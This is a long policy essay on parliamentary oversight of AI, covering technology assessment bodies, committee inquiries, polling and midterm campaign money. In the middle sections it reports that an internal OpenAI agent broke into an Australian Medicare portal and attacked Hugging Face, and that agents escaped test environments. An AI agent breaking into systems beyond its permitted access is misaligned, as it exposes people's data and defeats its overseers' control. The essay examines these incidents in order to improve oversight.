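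Congress now relies mainly on the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit body. GAO set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. The same year, the House voted $6 million to restart the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), but the Senate did not agree. The British and European Parliaments have smaller bodies, respectively the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) and the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, still known by its older initials, STOA.

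| | OTA | GAO's science team | POST | STOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1972–1995 | Since 2019 | Since 1989 | Since 1987 |
| Staff | About 140 | More than 100 | A small team of advisers, plus doctoral students on placements of about three months | A small secretariat; outside researchers write many of the studies |
| Typical work | Long studies with policy options | Long assessments and two-page briefings | Short notes based on published research and interviews, with outside review | Commissioned studies and workshops |
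| Who steers it | Board of 12 members of Congress | Head of GAO, who serves 15 years; committees request work | Board of MPs, peers and outside experts | Panel of members of the European Parliament |

POST and STOA cost less than OTA did, and POST is faster, but there is little evidence that either changes how members vote. A 2016 STOA study contributed to the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots, which asked the Commission to propose legislation. Members of the British Parliament cite POST's notes in debates. Parson finds that technology assessment has rarely guided decisions in advance and has often turned to easier questions or become a formality.

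Publishing more often could solve some of these problems. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads, published two interim updates in late 2025 because a yearly edition was too slow. A body like the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could do the same, with short updates every few months and long studies only for questions that will still matter in two years, such as liability. It would still lack access to models, because no existing body of this kind has a general power to make a developer hand one over for testing.

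Adjusted for inflation, OTA's old budget comes to nearly $50 million a year, half of what the draft Great American AI Act would have authorised for the federal testing centre. Congress should probably fund both OTA and the testing centre, since the centre answers to the executive.

### Committees for the future

Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Once each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee's 17 members write parliament's response. They also commission studies of new technology. The members are ordinary politicians who also sit on other committees, so they can use what they learn in lawmaking.

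In 2021 the committee held a hearing at which members questioned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It had noticed such models in the same year that the European Commission overlooked them in its proposal, but it seldom handles bills, and the EU was writing the law. A committee like this needs a way to influence legislation, such as the right to submit amendments or to require a reply from the committee that handles the bill.

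Chile, Lithuania, the Philippines and Uruguay have created similar committees, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *The role of parliaments in shaping our digital future*. Estonia, South Korea and the United Kingdom instead have expert bodies within parliament that study the future. Goni Romero chairs Uruguay's committee and wants the country to go slowly on AI law. As chair, he has warned people about changes to their jobs and pressed for training, which parliament can encourage without first deciding how to regulate frontier models.

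### What legislators know

Legislators certainly talk about AI more than they did. The figures that Bar-Siman-Tov collects, mostly from Stanford University's AI Index, show the following:

- Parliamentary proceedings that mention AI, across 75 countries and territories, grew more than ninefold between 2016 and 2024, to 1,889.
- American committee reports mentioned AI 136 times in 2023–24, up 84% on the previous Congress.
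- Members of Congress proposed 221 AI bills in 2024, and very few passed.
- American state legislatures enacted one AI law in 2016 and 131 in 2024.
- Of 114 countries surveyed, 39 passed at least one AI law between 2016 and 2024, for a total of 204 laws.

Ninefold growth over eight years means the count doubled about every 30 months, while the length of task AI could complete doubled about every seven. The 2024 total was only about 25 proceedings per territory. These figures measure attention to AI, which is much easier to acquire than an understanding of it. Because they are based on mentions of a phrase, a two-hour inquiry may count no more than a passing remark about chatbots.

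There is little direct evidence about how well legislators understand AI. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and 2023. Many felt poorly informed and unprepared to make decisions about AI, though most supported government oversight of it. National legislators have more staff, so they may do better. In 2022 the Royal Statistical Society asked 101 British MPs for the probability of getting two heads from two coin tosses, and 52% correctly answered 25%, up from 40% a decade earlier. That result is still discouraging, because Parliament might have to set a ceiling on catastrophic risk.

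The quality of information doesn't always determine whether it gets legislators' attention. In a field experiment, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI. Messages built around a story attracted about as much engagement as messages built around expert information. This helps campaigners on every side, including those whose stories are untrue.

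Legislators can learn about AI. Amira Saber, an Egyptian member of parliament, told the forum that she took several short courses and interviewed people before drafting her country's first parliamentary bill on AI governance, because "you can't regulate something which you don't know". Sixty other members endorsed the bill. Alex Read, in a brief for WFD, suggests workshops for members in the short term and, within five years, specialist staff and permanent units on AI. The staff matter more than the workshops, because members leave at elections and a course on 2024 models is of limited use in 2027.

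Parliaments in poorer countries have the least help. The Inter-Parliamentary Union reports that parliaments' use of digital technology is generally above the global average in rich countries and below it in poorer ones. At the forum, Hossam Elgamal, who represents African businesses in internet governance, listed shortages of electricity, computing power, data and scientists, and added that many countries have no regulator able to enforce an AI law. Few of these parliaments will ever have a frontier developer to regulate, but they will still have to judge systems built abroad, often relying on what the seller tells them.

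### An executive with AI

Governments' own use of AI may weaken parliaments even if legislatures pass every AI law in time. De Vrieze's *AI integration in lawmaking requires a parliamentary change process* describes executives as early adopters of AI whose tools legislatures cannot examine properly. His *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance*, from the University of Birmingham, predicts that power will shift further towards the executive within a few years unless other branches obtain similar technology. De Vrieze works for WFD, which works to strengthen parliaments. The mechanism he describes is plausible, but he does not measure any shift in power.

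The figures on adoption give his claim only modest support. According to Bar-Siman-Tov, the share of parliaments using AI rose from 10% in 2020 to 29% in 2024, mostly for routine tasks such as transcription, and only 3% used it to draft bills or manage amendments. In Britain, a 2023 National Audit Office survey found that 37% of 87 government bodies had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes. The two surveys cover different countries and years, but they don't suggest that executives were far ahead of parliaments. The gap may have widened since, as American federal agencies reported more than 1,700 uses in 2024, over twice as many as a year earlier.

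Suppose a parliamentary committee has 2,000 staff hours a year to check 1,000 new regulations, or two hours for each. If ministries use AI to draft twice as many, the committee has one hour for each. Its staff could use AI to read faster, but the members would still have to decide what matters and debate it, with no more time than before. A parliament could respond by limiting how many regulations ministers may submit at once, which requires no technology.

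AI can also help legislators with work that only ministries used to do. De Vrieze mentions tools at France's National Assembly that use public data to estimate the fiscal and social effects of a proposal. Deputies can use these estimates to question the finance ministry's figures. However, ministries keep their advantage wherever the government doesn't publish the data the tools need.

The claim that AI widens the executive's advantage over parliament is therefore probably right, though the size of the effect is unproven. Executives had more staff and information than parliaments before they had AI, and AI makes both more useful. Buying the same software for members will help a little. A legal right to the government's data, and to an explanation of how its automated systems reach decisions, would help much more, especially in countries whose parliaments cannot afford the software.

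## Whether parliamentary scrutiny changes what governments and companies do

Legislators already have a right to much information from governments and companies, and they mostly exercise that right through committees. A committee is a small group of legislators, normally from several parties, who follow one subject and can question people about it. Its formal investigations are usually called inquiries in Britain and Australia.

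### From terms of reference to follow-up

A British or Australian inquiry usually runs as follows:

1. The committee, or the chamber that created it, publishes terms of reference, which set out the questions it will try to answer.
2. It calls for written evidence, which anyone can send.
3. It chooses witnesses and questions them, mostly in public.
4. Staff draft a report, and members amend it and agree a final text. In Australia, those who disagree can attach a dissent.
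5. The government replies in writing.
6. The committee can call ministers back later to ask what they have done.

Ministers must reply to a committee's report but are free to reject its recommendations. Committees often neglect to follow up on the reply because by then their members are busy with another inquiry.

The US Congress has no general rule requiring the executive to respond to a committee's report. Its committees can instead put their recommendations into a bill, and they have more power to compel testimony.

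| | United Kingdom | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand evidence | Most select committees | Usually the chair, by subpoena | Most committees of either chamber |
| Penalty for refusing | In practice, a reprimand | Up to a year in prison, if the Justice Department prosecutes | Up to six months in prison, or a fine of up to A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company |
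| Reach over foreigners abroad | None in practice | Very little | None in practice |
| Time for the government to reply | Two months | No general duty | Three months for the Senate, six for the House |

The British Parliament's power to compel witnesses to give evidence is largely unenforceable. In 2019 the House of Commons found Dominic Cummings, a political strategist, in contempt for refusing to give evidence, and admonished him. He became the prime minister's chief adviser less than four months later.

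Committees find it even harder to compel foreign companies. Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly refused to appear before a Commons committee in 2018, and it could not force him to while he stayed in California. The same committee did get internal Facebook documents from the head of a small American software firm that was suing Facebook. He had them with him on a visit to London, so Parliament sent an officer to his hotel to demand them. The committee later published many of them, but committees cannot count on such visits.

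Most frontier AI developers are American, so Congress has by far the most useful power. In 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for sex. Its chief executive refused to comply, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue him, and the courts ordered him to produce the documents. Backpage closed its adult section just before the subcommittee's hearing in January 2017. This is one of the clearest cases of scrutiny changing what a company does, and it took over a year.

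A subpoena is weaker against the president's allies. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) points out that a chair can demand documents but cannot force the administration to comply. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute anyone who refuses. If an AI executive whom President Trump likes defies a Democratic committee in 2027, the committee may have to ask a court to enforce its subpoena, as the Senate did with Backpage.

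### Patrols and alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for legislators to check on government agencies. In a "police patrol", legislators look for problems in agencies' work. With "fire alarms", they give citizens and interest groups the means to complain, and act when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers alarms, because patrols spend time on agencies that are behaving well, while a member who responds to a complaint earns a voter's gratitude. A Congress that holds few routine hearings is therefore not necessarily neglecting its job.

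In 2024 an Australian Senate committee held a broad inquiry into AI, taking evidence on topics from productivity to copyright. Its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) recommended a new law on high-risk uses of AI across the economy. The committee also complained about developers' "disappointing avoidance" of its questions, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its reply on 1 April 2026, 16 months after the report. By then it had decided to rely mainly on existing laws.

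In September 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website in June. The news had a much faster effect, and within seven weeks his government announced binding rules for frontier developers.

Alarms are less suited to extreme risks because they may ring only after the damage is done. They also depend on somebody noticing the problem and having a reason to report it. Hugging Face noticed that it was under attack in July and made the attack public, but the Australian government did not know its systems had been broken into until the company responsible told it.

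### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

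The best account of what happened next comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. A minister released them on 23 November at the request of one senator, Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on them, from which the delays work out as follows:

| Stage | Dates | Days | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Monitoring during training |
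| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | A legal deadline for reporting |
| Officials know, or could know, but the prime minister's office does not | 10 to 19 September | 9 | A proper point of contact |

The first figure is a maximum and the second a minimum, because OpenAI's security team recorded the breach on or before 12 August. The third stage began with an email sent at 2.42am to an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency read the email until the next afternoon.

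Most of the public anger was about OpenAI's silence in August and September, but a duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the 92-day delay by about 26 days. The larger problem was that OpenAI didn't know what its own agent had done. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, it found out only because the attack on Hugging Face led it to review old training runs.

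Parliament had set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August, before anyone in Canberra knew that OpenAI's models had breached Australian government websites. The committee was therefore able to question OpenAI within two weeks of Albanese's announcement. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declined to attend and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who appeared in Sydney on 6 October and began with an apology. The apology was less of a concession than it looked, because SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) had reported one a week earlier.

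Committee members asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. Kwon answered that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, which was "not good enough", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said OpenAI now monitored training in real time and would notify victims before it fully understood an incident. The week before, the company had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Kwon also said OpenAI would support compulsory incident reporting. Anthropic's witness said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach.

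OpenAI had evidently changed its practice before the committee questioned Kwon, so the questions did not cause the change. The prospect of answering them in public may have contributed, along with press coverage. Kwon's promises are also now on the record, so a later committee can check whether OpenAI has kept them.

Darcie Newland of the Working with Women Alliance, writing in The Point's *AI Select Committee*, complained that the committee used the session to let AI companies advertise themselves and did not ask about harms that are already widespread, such as fake sexual images and discrimination in hiring. A committee that meets in response to a particular concern will naturally ask about that concern. Nobody at a single hearing can report a harm spread thinly over thousands of women, which is a good argument for routine monitoring.

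### How much did the Australian committee cause?

On 12 October the committee sent the prime minister a letter of early advice. Its main recommendations, listed in Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), were to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, give security agencies early access to new models when developers train in Australia, and review how the government protects its own data. On 10 November the government announced that frontier developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and that a new regulator would enforce these requirements. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the government said the measures aligned with the committee's letter.

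There are two reasons to doubt that the committee's scrutiny led to its recommendation being adopted in 29 days. The government had already said it would introduce legislation on frontier models by the end of the year, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relays a report by Australia's ABC. The prime minister's office had also seen the letter before the committee sent it. A senior adviser marked up a copy, suggesting changes and writing "fine" beside some passages, The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports. David Pocock, an independent senator on the committee, said he feared the committee was serving "a political purpose". The Labor chair and her Liberal co-chair insisted it was working independently.

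It isn't surprising if ministers accept recommendations they helped to choose. But the committee was probably still useful. It got the main opposition party to agree to independent checks on AI companies, which should make a law easier to pass and harder to repeal. In its final report in late November, the committee also worked through details that the government had left open. For example, one of its 46 recommendations would stop regulators from penalising a company based on what it discloses in certain compulsory reports, though they could still investigate independently. That would give companies less reason to hide incidents, but some would escape penalties.

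The final report also calls for a standing parliamentary committee on AI. Parliament's audit committee had asked for something similar in February 2025, in the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*, so that members could monitor the technology continuously. The government may find this recommendation less attractive because the committee would also scrutinise the government's own work.

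### Britain, Ireland and South Africa

Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights began an inquiry into AI in July 2025, asking whether existing law protects people's privacy, protects them from discrimination, and gives them a remedy when AI violates their rights. In its September 2026 report, the committee called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. Under the usual two-month rule, ministers had to reply by mid-November, but they were free to reject the recommendations.

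A second British committee, on business and science, has asked for a bill. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises its report, which lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but other evidence showed that each company sets its own threshold for "unsafe" and judges whether it has met it. Former employees described contracts and financial incentives that discourage staff from speaking up. Companies were unlikely to volunteer that, so the hearings produced information that Parliament would otherwise have struggled to get. The committee wants a regulator that can pause risky training and block a release, and it wants ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

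The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026) describes more routine monitoring by the Irish and South African parliaments. Ireland has a joint committee that examines AI across all departments, with a mandate of two and a half years. Its broad remit suits a country that has divided enforcement of the EU's AI Act among 15 regulators. In an interim report in December 2025, the committee asked the government to strengthen those regulators and set up a body to track skills. James Geoghegan, its deputy chair, thinks a permanent committee may be best. Much of the committee's work so far has been on education, justice, public services and deepfakes, not on frontier models, even though several leading AI companies have large offices in Ireland.

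In South Africa, an existing committee on communications has been examining the government's plans for a national AI policy. The government published a draft in early 2026 but withdrew it after comments from the public, some of whom had noticed that AI had written parts of it. The Inter-Parliamentary Union does not credit the committee with the withdrawal, which seems to have resulted more from public consultation. The committee has found gaps in the laws on personal data and cybercrime, which were not designed for automated decisions, and it plans to amend the law on electronic communications.

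### Senator Hawley's sixteen questions

On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent Sam Altman a letter about the attack on Hugging Face, with a deadline of 1 October. He asked 16 questions, including why OpenAI had continued testing after seeing signs of trouble. He also wanted a list of every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had escaped a test environment or broken into other systems.

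Hawley asked good questions in his OpenAI probe, but he partly assumed the answers. He wrote that there was evidence that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior", relying on a METR investigation that had not tried to establish when OpenAI knew. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that METR mainly examined one week in July and did not review OpenAI's own investigation. Hawley's complaint that the investigators could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity was better supported.

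OpenAI responded publicly that it had already conducted "an extensive investigation" and published a detailed report, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. Members of the House had earlier asked for internal incident logs by 24 August, and the company supplied some of them a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The article also calls Hawley's investigation a "mild concession" to public opposition to the industry. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

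That may be too harsh, but the probe has two weaknesses. A letter has no legal force unless the committee follows it with a subpoena. Hawley will also lose his chairmanship in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate, and his successor may not care about his 16 questions. Democrats have their own plans, which Hendrix and Jackson (2026) are collecting in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Lau and colleagues report that these include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, and that Senator Ed Markey predicts a large number of subpoenas.

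### Sixty-eight countries

The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) is an online list of what national parliaments have done about AI. By 25 May 2026 it covered 68 countries, about a third of the world's total.

The union counts very different things as actions. Bahrain's entry includes a discussion session and a law that one chamber approved. Algeria's includes a seminar on cybercrime, and Cyprus's includes a conference. Burkina Faso's says the assembly required a minister to explain the country's progress on AI, which is real scrutiny, but the list does not record whether the minister changed anything as a result. Australia's entry describes the recommendations of the 2024 Senate committee but omits that the government took 16 months to reply.

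Parliaments supply the information themselves, and it can go out of date. The Canadian entry still lists a House of Commons committee as discussing Bill C-27, which contained a law on AI, although the bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. Measuring influence would require tracking what happened to each recommendation.

### How often governments do what committees ask

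In *Selective Influence* (2011), Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London studied whether the government acted on recommendations made by seven House of Commons committees between 1997 and 2010. For a sample of recommendations, they checked the government's written replies to see whether ministers had accepted them, then looked for evidence that the government had carried them out. They also interviewed committee members, staff and officials.

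The government accepted about 40% of the recommendations, wholly or partly, and carried out a similar share. It was more likely to accept recommendations for small changes, but about a third of those for major changes also succeeded. At the same rate, Australia's government would accept about 18 of its committee's 46 recommendations.

These figures could be too high as a measure of influence, because committees sometimes recommend what a minister already plans. The affair of the marked-up letter shows how that can happen. The figures could also be too low. Russell and Benton found that much of a committee's influence never appears in a government reply. Officials told them they prepared policies more carefully because they expected questions from a committee. Committees also drew ministers' attention to neglected subjects and gave outside experts a way to reach them.

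American evidence supports this. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler found that 20 extra days of hearings into the executive in a month lowered the president's approval rating by about 2.5 percentage points. That gives a president some reason to avoid such hearings.

There is less research on whether committees change what companies do. In a well-known British case, Sir Philip Green sold the retailer BHS for £1 while its pension fund was badly short of money. Two Commons committees questioned him for hours in 2016, and the following year he agreed to pay up to £363 million into the pension scheme. But the Pensions Regulator had begun legal action against him in the meantime, so he faced a legal threat as well as public embarrassment. Frontier AI in Britain has no regulator with comparable powers, so a committee can only embarrass a developer it criticises.

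### What committees can't see

Trade secrets are less of a legal obstacle to parliamentary scrutiny than companies suggest. Both Congress and the British Parliament can demand commercially confidential documents, and the law protects members who publish them in the course of their work. But AI companies provide most of their evidence voluntarily, so a committee that publishes a company's secrets will receive fewer in future.

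Some secrecy is justified. Government testers try to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid, and publishing the full results would help people who want to do these things. But ministers can use the same reason to hide that a test went badly or that they never ran it, and a committee without security clearance cannot tell when they are doing so.

The most serious problem is that often only the companies have the evidence. When Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had found no breaches, no member could check, because only Anthropic has the transcripts. The statement may well be true, but OpenAI would presumably have said the same in July, in good faith, and been wrong. Expert staff help members ask better questions, but members still need access to the records to check the answers.

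### Too many committees

AI affects security, trade, employment, health and crime, and legislatures have a committee for each. Hawley investigated OpenAI as chairman of a subcommittee on disaster management. Senator Chris Van Hollen separately asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models, and House members sent their own letters. A company can give each of them a partial answer, leaving no single member with all the information.

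The Nvidia affair shows how classified information can complicate scrutiny. In November 2026 three House committees were preparing to question Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, about how the company's advanced chips had reached China despite export controls. The Republican majority then dropped the Intelligence Committee from the interviews, according to International Business Times' *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026). A spokesperson said that the other two committees would cover unclassified matters and that the Intelligence Committee would hold a separate classified session. Democrats replied that the chairman had not yet requested one. The risk that a witness reveals classified facts in an ordinary interview is real, but the members who receive regular intelligence briefings are the ones most likely to notice a misleading answer.

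One remedy is a select committee, a temporary panel that deals with a single subject. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker of the House in January, declined in October to rule one out for AI. Lau and colleagues report that in November, incoming chairs of existing committees were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI, but he lost the contest for the Democratic leadership to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not given his view.

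The chairs of existing committees have partly selfish motives for opposing a new AI committee, but their argument has some merit. Existing committees have experienced staff and the authority to send bills to the floor. A new committee would take months to hire people, and companies would lobby its members from the first day. The select committee on climate change that the House set up in 2019 produced a long and respectable report, but it could neither issue subpoenas nor approve bills because the established committees kept those powers. An AI committee with the same limits would mainly give executives another place to make prepared statements.

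A new congressional committee on AI would be worth having if it had subpoena power. The Australian committee could react quickly to the Medicare breach because it already existed, and its members came from both chambers and several parties. Congress could leave legislation to its existing committees and assign investigations to the new one.

### Better alarms

Compulsory incident reporting would make warnings less dependent on developers' goodwill. The British and Australian committees both want it, and the British one would include near misses. But the reports would go to the executive, which may be slow to pass them on, as it was in Canberra, or may withhold embarrassing ones. At almost no cost, a legislature could require that a named committee get a copy at the same time, in confidence where necessary, so that ministers are not the only people who know.

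Employees can also raise alarms, since they see incidents that a company has not recognised or does not want to report. California's SB 53 protects staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general or to federal authorities. In Britain, it has been a crime since 1892 to punish someone for giving evidence to a parliamentary committee. But neither Britain nor Australia can do much for an engineer in San Francisco whose employer could sue in an American court for breach of a confidentiality agreement. A US federal law protecting disclosures to Congress would help far more people, and other parliaments would learn from what became public.

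Closed briefings let a committee examine secrets that it has good reason to keep. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee hears classified evidence and then publishes a report, from which the prime minister can remove sensitive passages. The public has to trust the members, who may come to sympathise with the agencies they meet every month. There is probably no better way to handle the results of weapons tests, but closed briefings would be a bad way to handle something like the Medicare breach, where the main facts were embarrassing but harmless to publish.

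In November, House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with two Democrats and a Republican as co-chairs and more than two dozen members. A caucus is an informal association with no power to demand evidence or approve bills. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to act as a rapid-response group after AI incidents, using members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what went wrong. It could give Congress a first account within days, much faster than a formal investigation. But industry contacts can choose what to tell members, and if they say nothing, the caucus will have to ask a committee chair for a subpoena.

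## How voters, campaign money and lobbying act on legislators

Two networks of political groups funded by AI companies and investors spent about $117 million in the election that will give Democrats subpoena power from January. People who trust legislators to govern AI do so mainly because voters can remove them, but sceptics doubt that voters are the ones legislators listen to.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. One clause in an AI bill could cost a developer billions of dollars, but hardly any voters will read it. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed changes to American policy with what the public, the affluent and interest groups wanted. They found that the average citizen's wishes had almost no independent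 effect. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agree on most issues, so ordinary voters often get what they want anyway.

Other sceptics worry that legislators will respond too readily to public opinion after a scare. In 1991, after several severe dog attacks, the British Parliament rushed through the Dangerous Dogs Act, which banned four types of dog, but hospital admissions for dog bites in England rose over the following decades.

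### What people tell pollsters

The most quoted American figure comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). In February and March, the center asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. 65% said too little (77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans), and 8% said too much. When the center asked again in June and July, 68% said too little, a small enough change that it could be due to chance.

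The question doesn't mention cost or define "regulate", so someone who wants labels on fake images gives the same answer as someone who wants to ban superintelligence. In the spring survey, 52% also wanted the federal government to take the lead, while 15% wanted the states to, but that doesn't mean the 52% want Congress to stop California from acting.

Poll questions are more useful to legislators when they mention a trade-off. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults in late September, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Very few of the 2,051 adults in another survey that month wanted to stop AI altogether, and more wanted to slow it down, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most also wanted the United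 States to develop AI faster than China, which will be hard to combine with slowing down.

British opinion looks similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024, and 72% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. Also, 88% said it was important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm.

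Americans may not be able to get stricter AI rules by voting for them. Respondents to a poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) had little confidence in either party to manage AI. Voting out a legislator won't change AI rules if the replacement would vote the same way.

### Electricity bills, jobs and extinction

In a November NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their vote for Congress (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Lau and colleagues write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI.

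That reading overstates AI's importance to voters, because the poll put AI and data centres together and a voter could call them a major factor while caring more about something else. In an October poll of 1,119 adults, also reported in EconoTimes, 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy. After the election, Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that most of the roughly 80,000 voters surveyed named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue.

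Voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, and the industry lost all but one, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, though other counts differ slightly. But people mostly oppose data centres for local reasons. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, and that group includes people with no particular fear of catastrophe.

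ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos polled people about each danger separately, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The table combines their results with Annenberg's summer figure on data centres and lists the kind of law that would address each concern.

| Concern | Share of Americans | Law that would address it |
|---|---|---|
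| A data centre nearby | 61% oppose one in their area | Planning limits; making data centres pay for new power lines |
| AI hacking secure systems | 73% see a high risk | Security duties and incident reports |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% see a high risk | Retraining, benefits, taxes |
| Human extinction | 33% see a high risk (40% of Democrats, 24% of Republicans) | Tests and limits for frontier models |

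The wording of poll questions strongly affects the results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival, more than twice the share who call the risk high. Both results can be right, since people often worry about things they consider unlikely.

A legislator who won by opposing a data centre has a mandate on data centres, but not on emergency orders or licensed verifiers. A frontier safety law also won't lower electricity bills. For legislators who want such a law, Quinnipiac's 86% figure is better evidence than the exit poll.

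### The money in the 2026 midterms

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on an election if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the larger industry network, wants a national framework instead of what Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* calls a patchwork of state rules. Public First wants stricter regulation. The totals below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). The donors come from Scripps News' review of federal filings, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

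| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Spent in the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

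Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the network that wants transparency from AI companies, does not have to name its own donors, and as of April 2026 it had disclosed only Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in June. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries altogether, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Nearly 30% of that went toward defeating Bores. This spending may have hurt him, but his supporters at Public First spent almost twice as much as his opponents.

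Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House. Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him. But he had already represented San Francisco in the state Senate for almost ten years, so he might well have won without the money or the AI bills. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, also won.

The industry's most embarrassing defeat was in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, where its groups spent over $4 million on Republican Senator Darline Graham.

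### What these results can show

Win rates are very weak evidence of what campaign money achieves. Leading the Future had an 85% win rate, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

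Voters also weren't necessarily judging a candidate's position on AI. News Times (2026) describes an AI-funded advertisement that praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs. If she won because of it, that would show that advertising works, but not what Oregonians think of AI.

Concentrating on primaries makes sense. In a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman estimated that campaign contact and advertising persuade almost nobody in a general election, where most people vote for their usual party. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't use party to choose between them.

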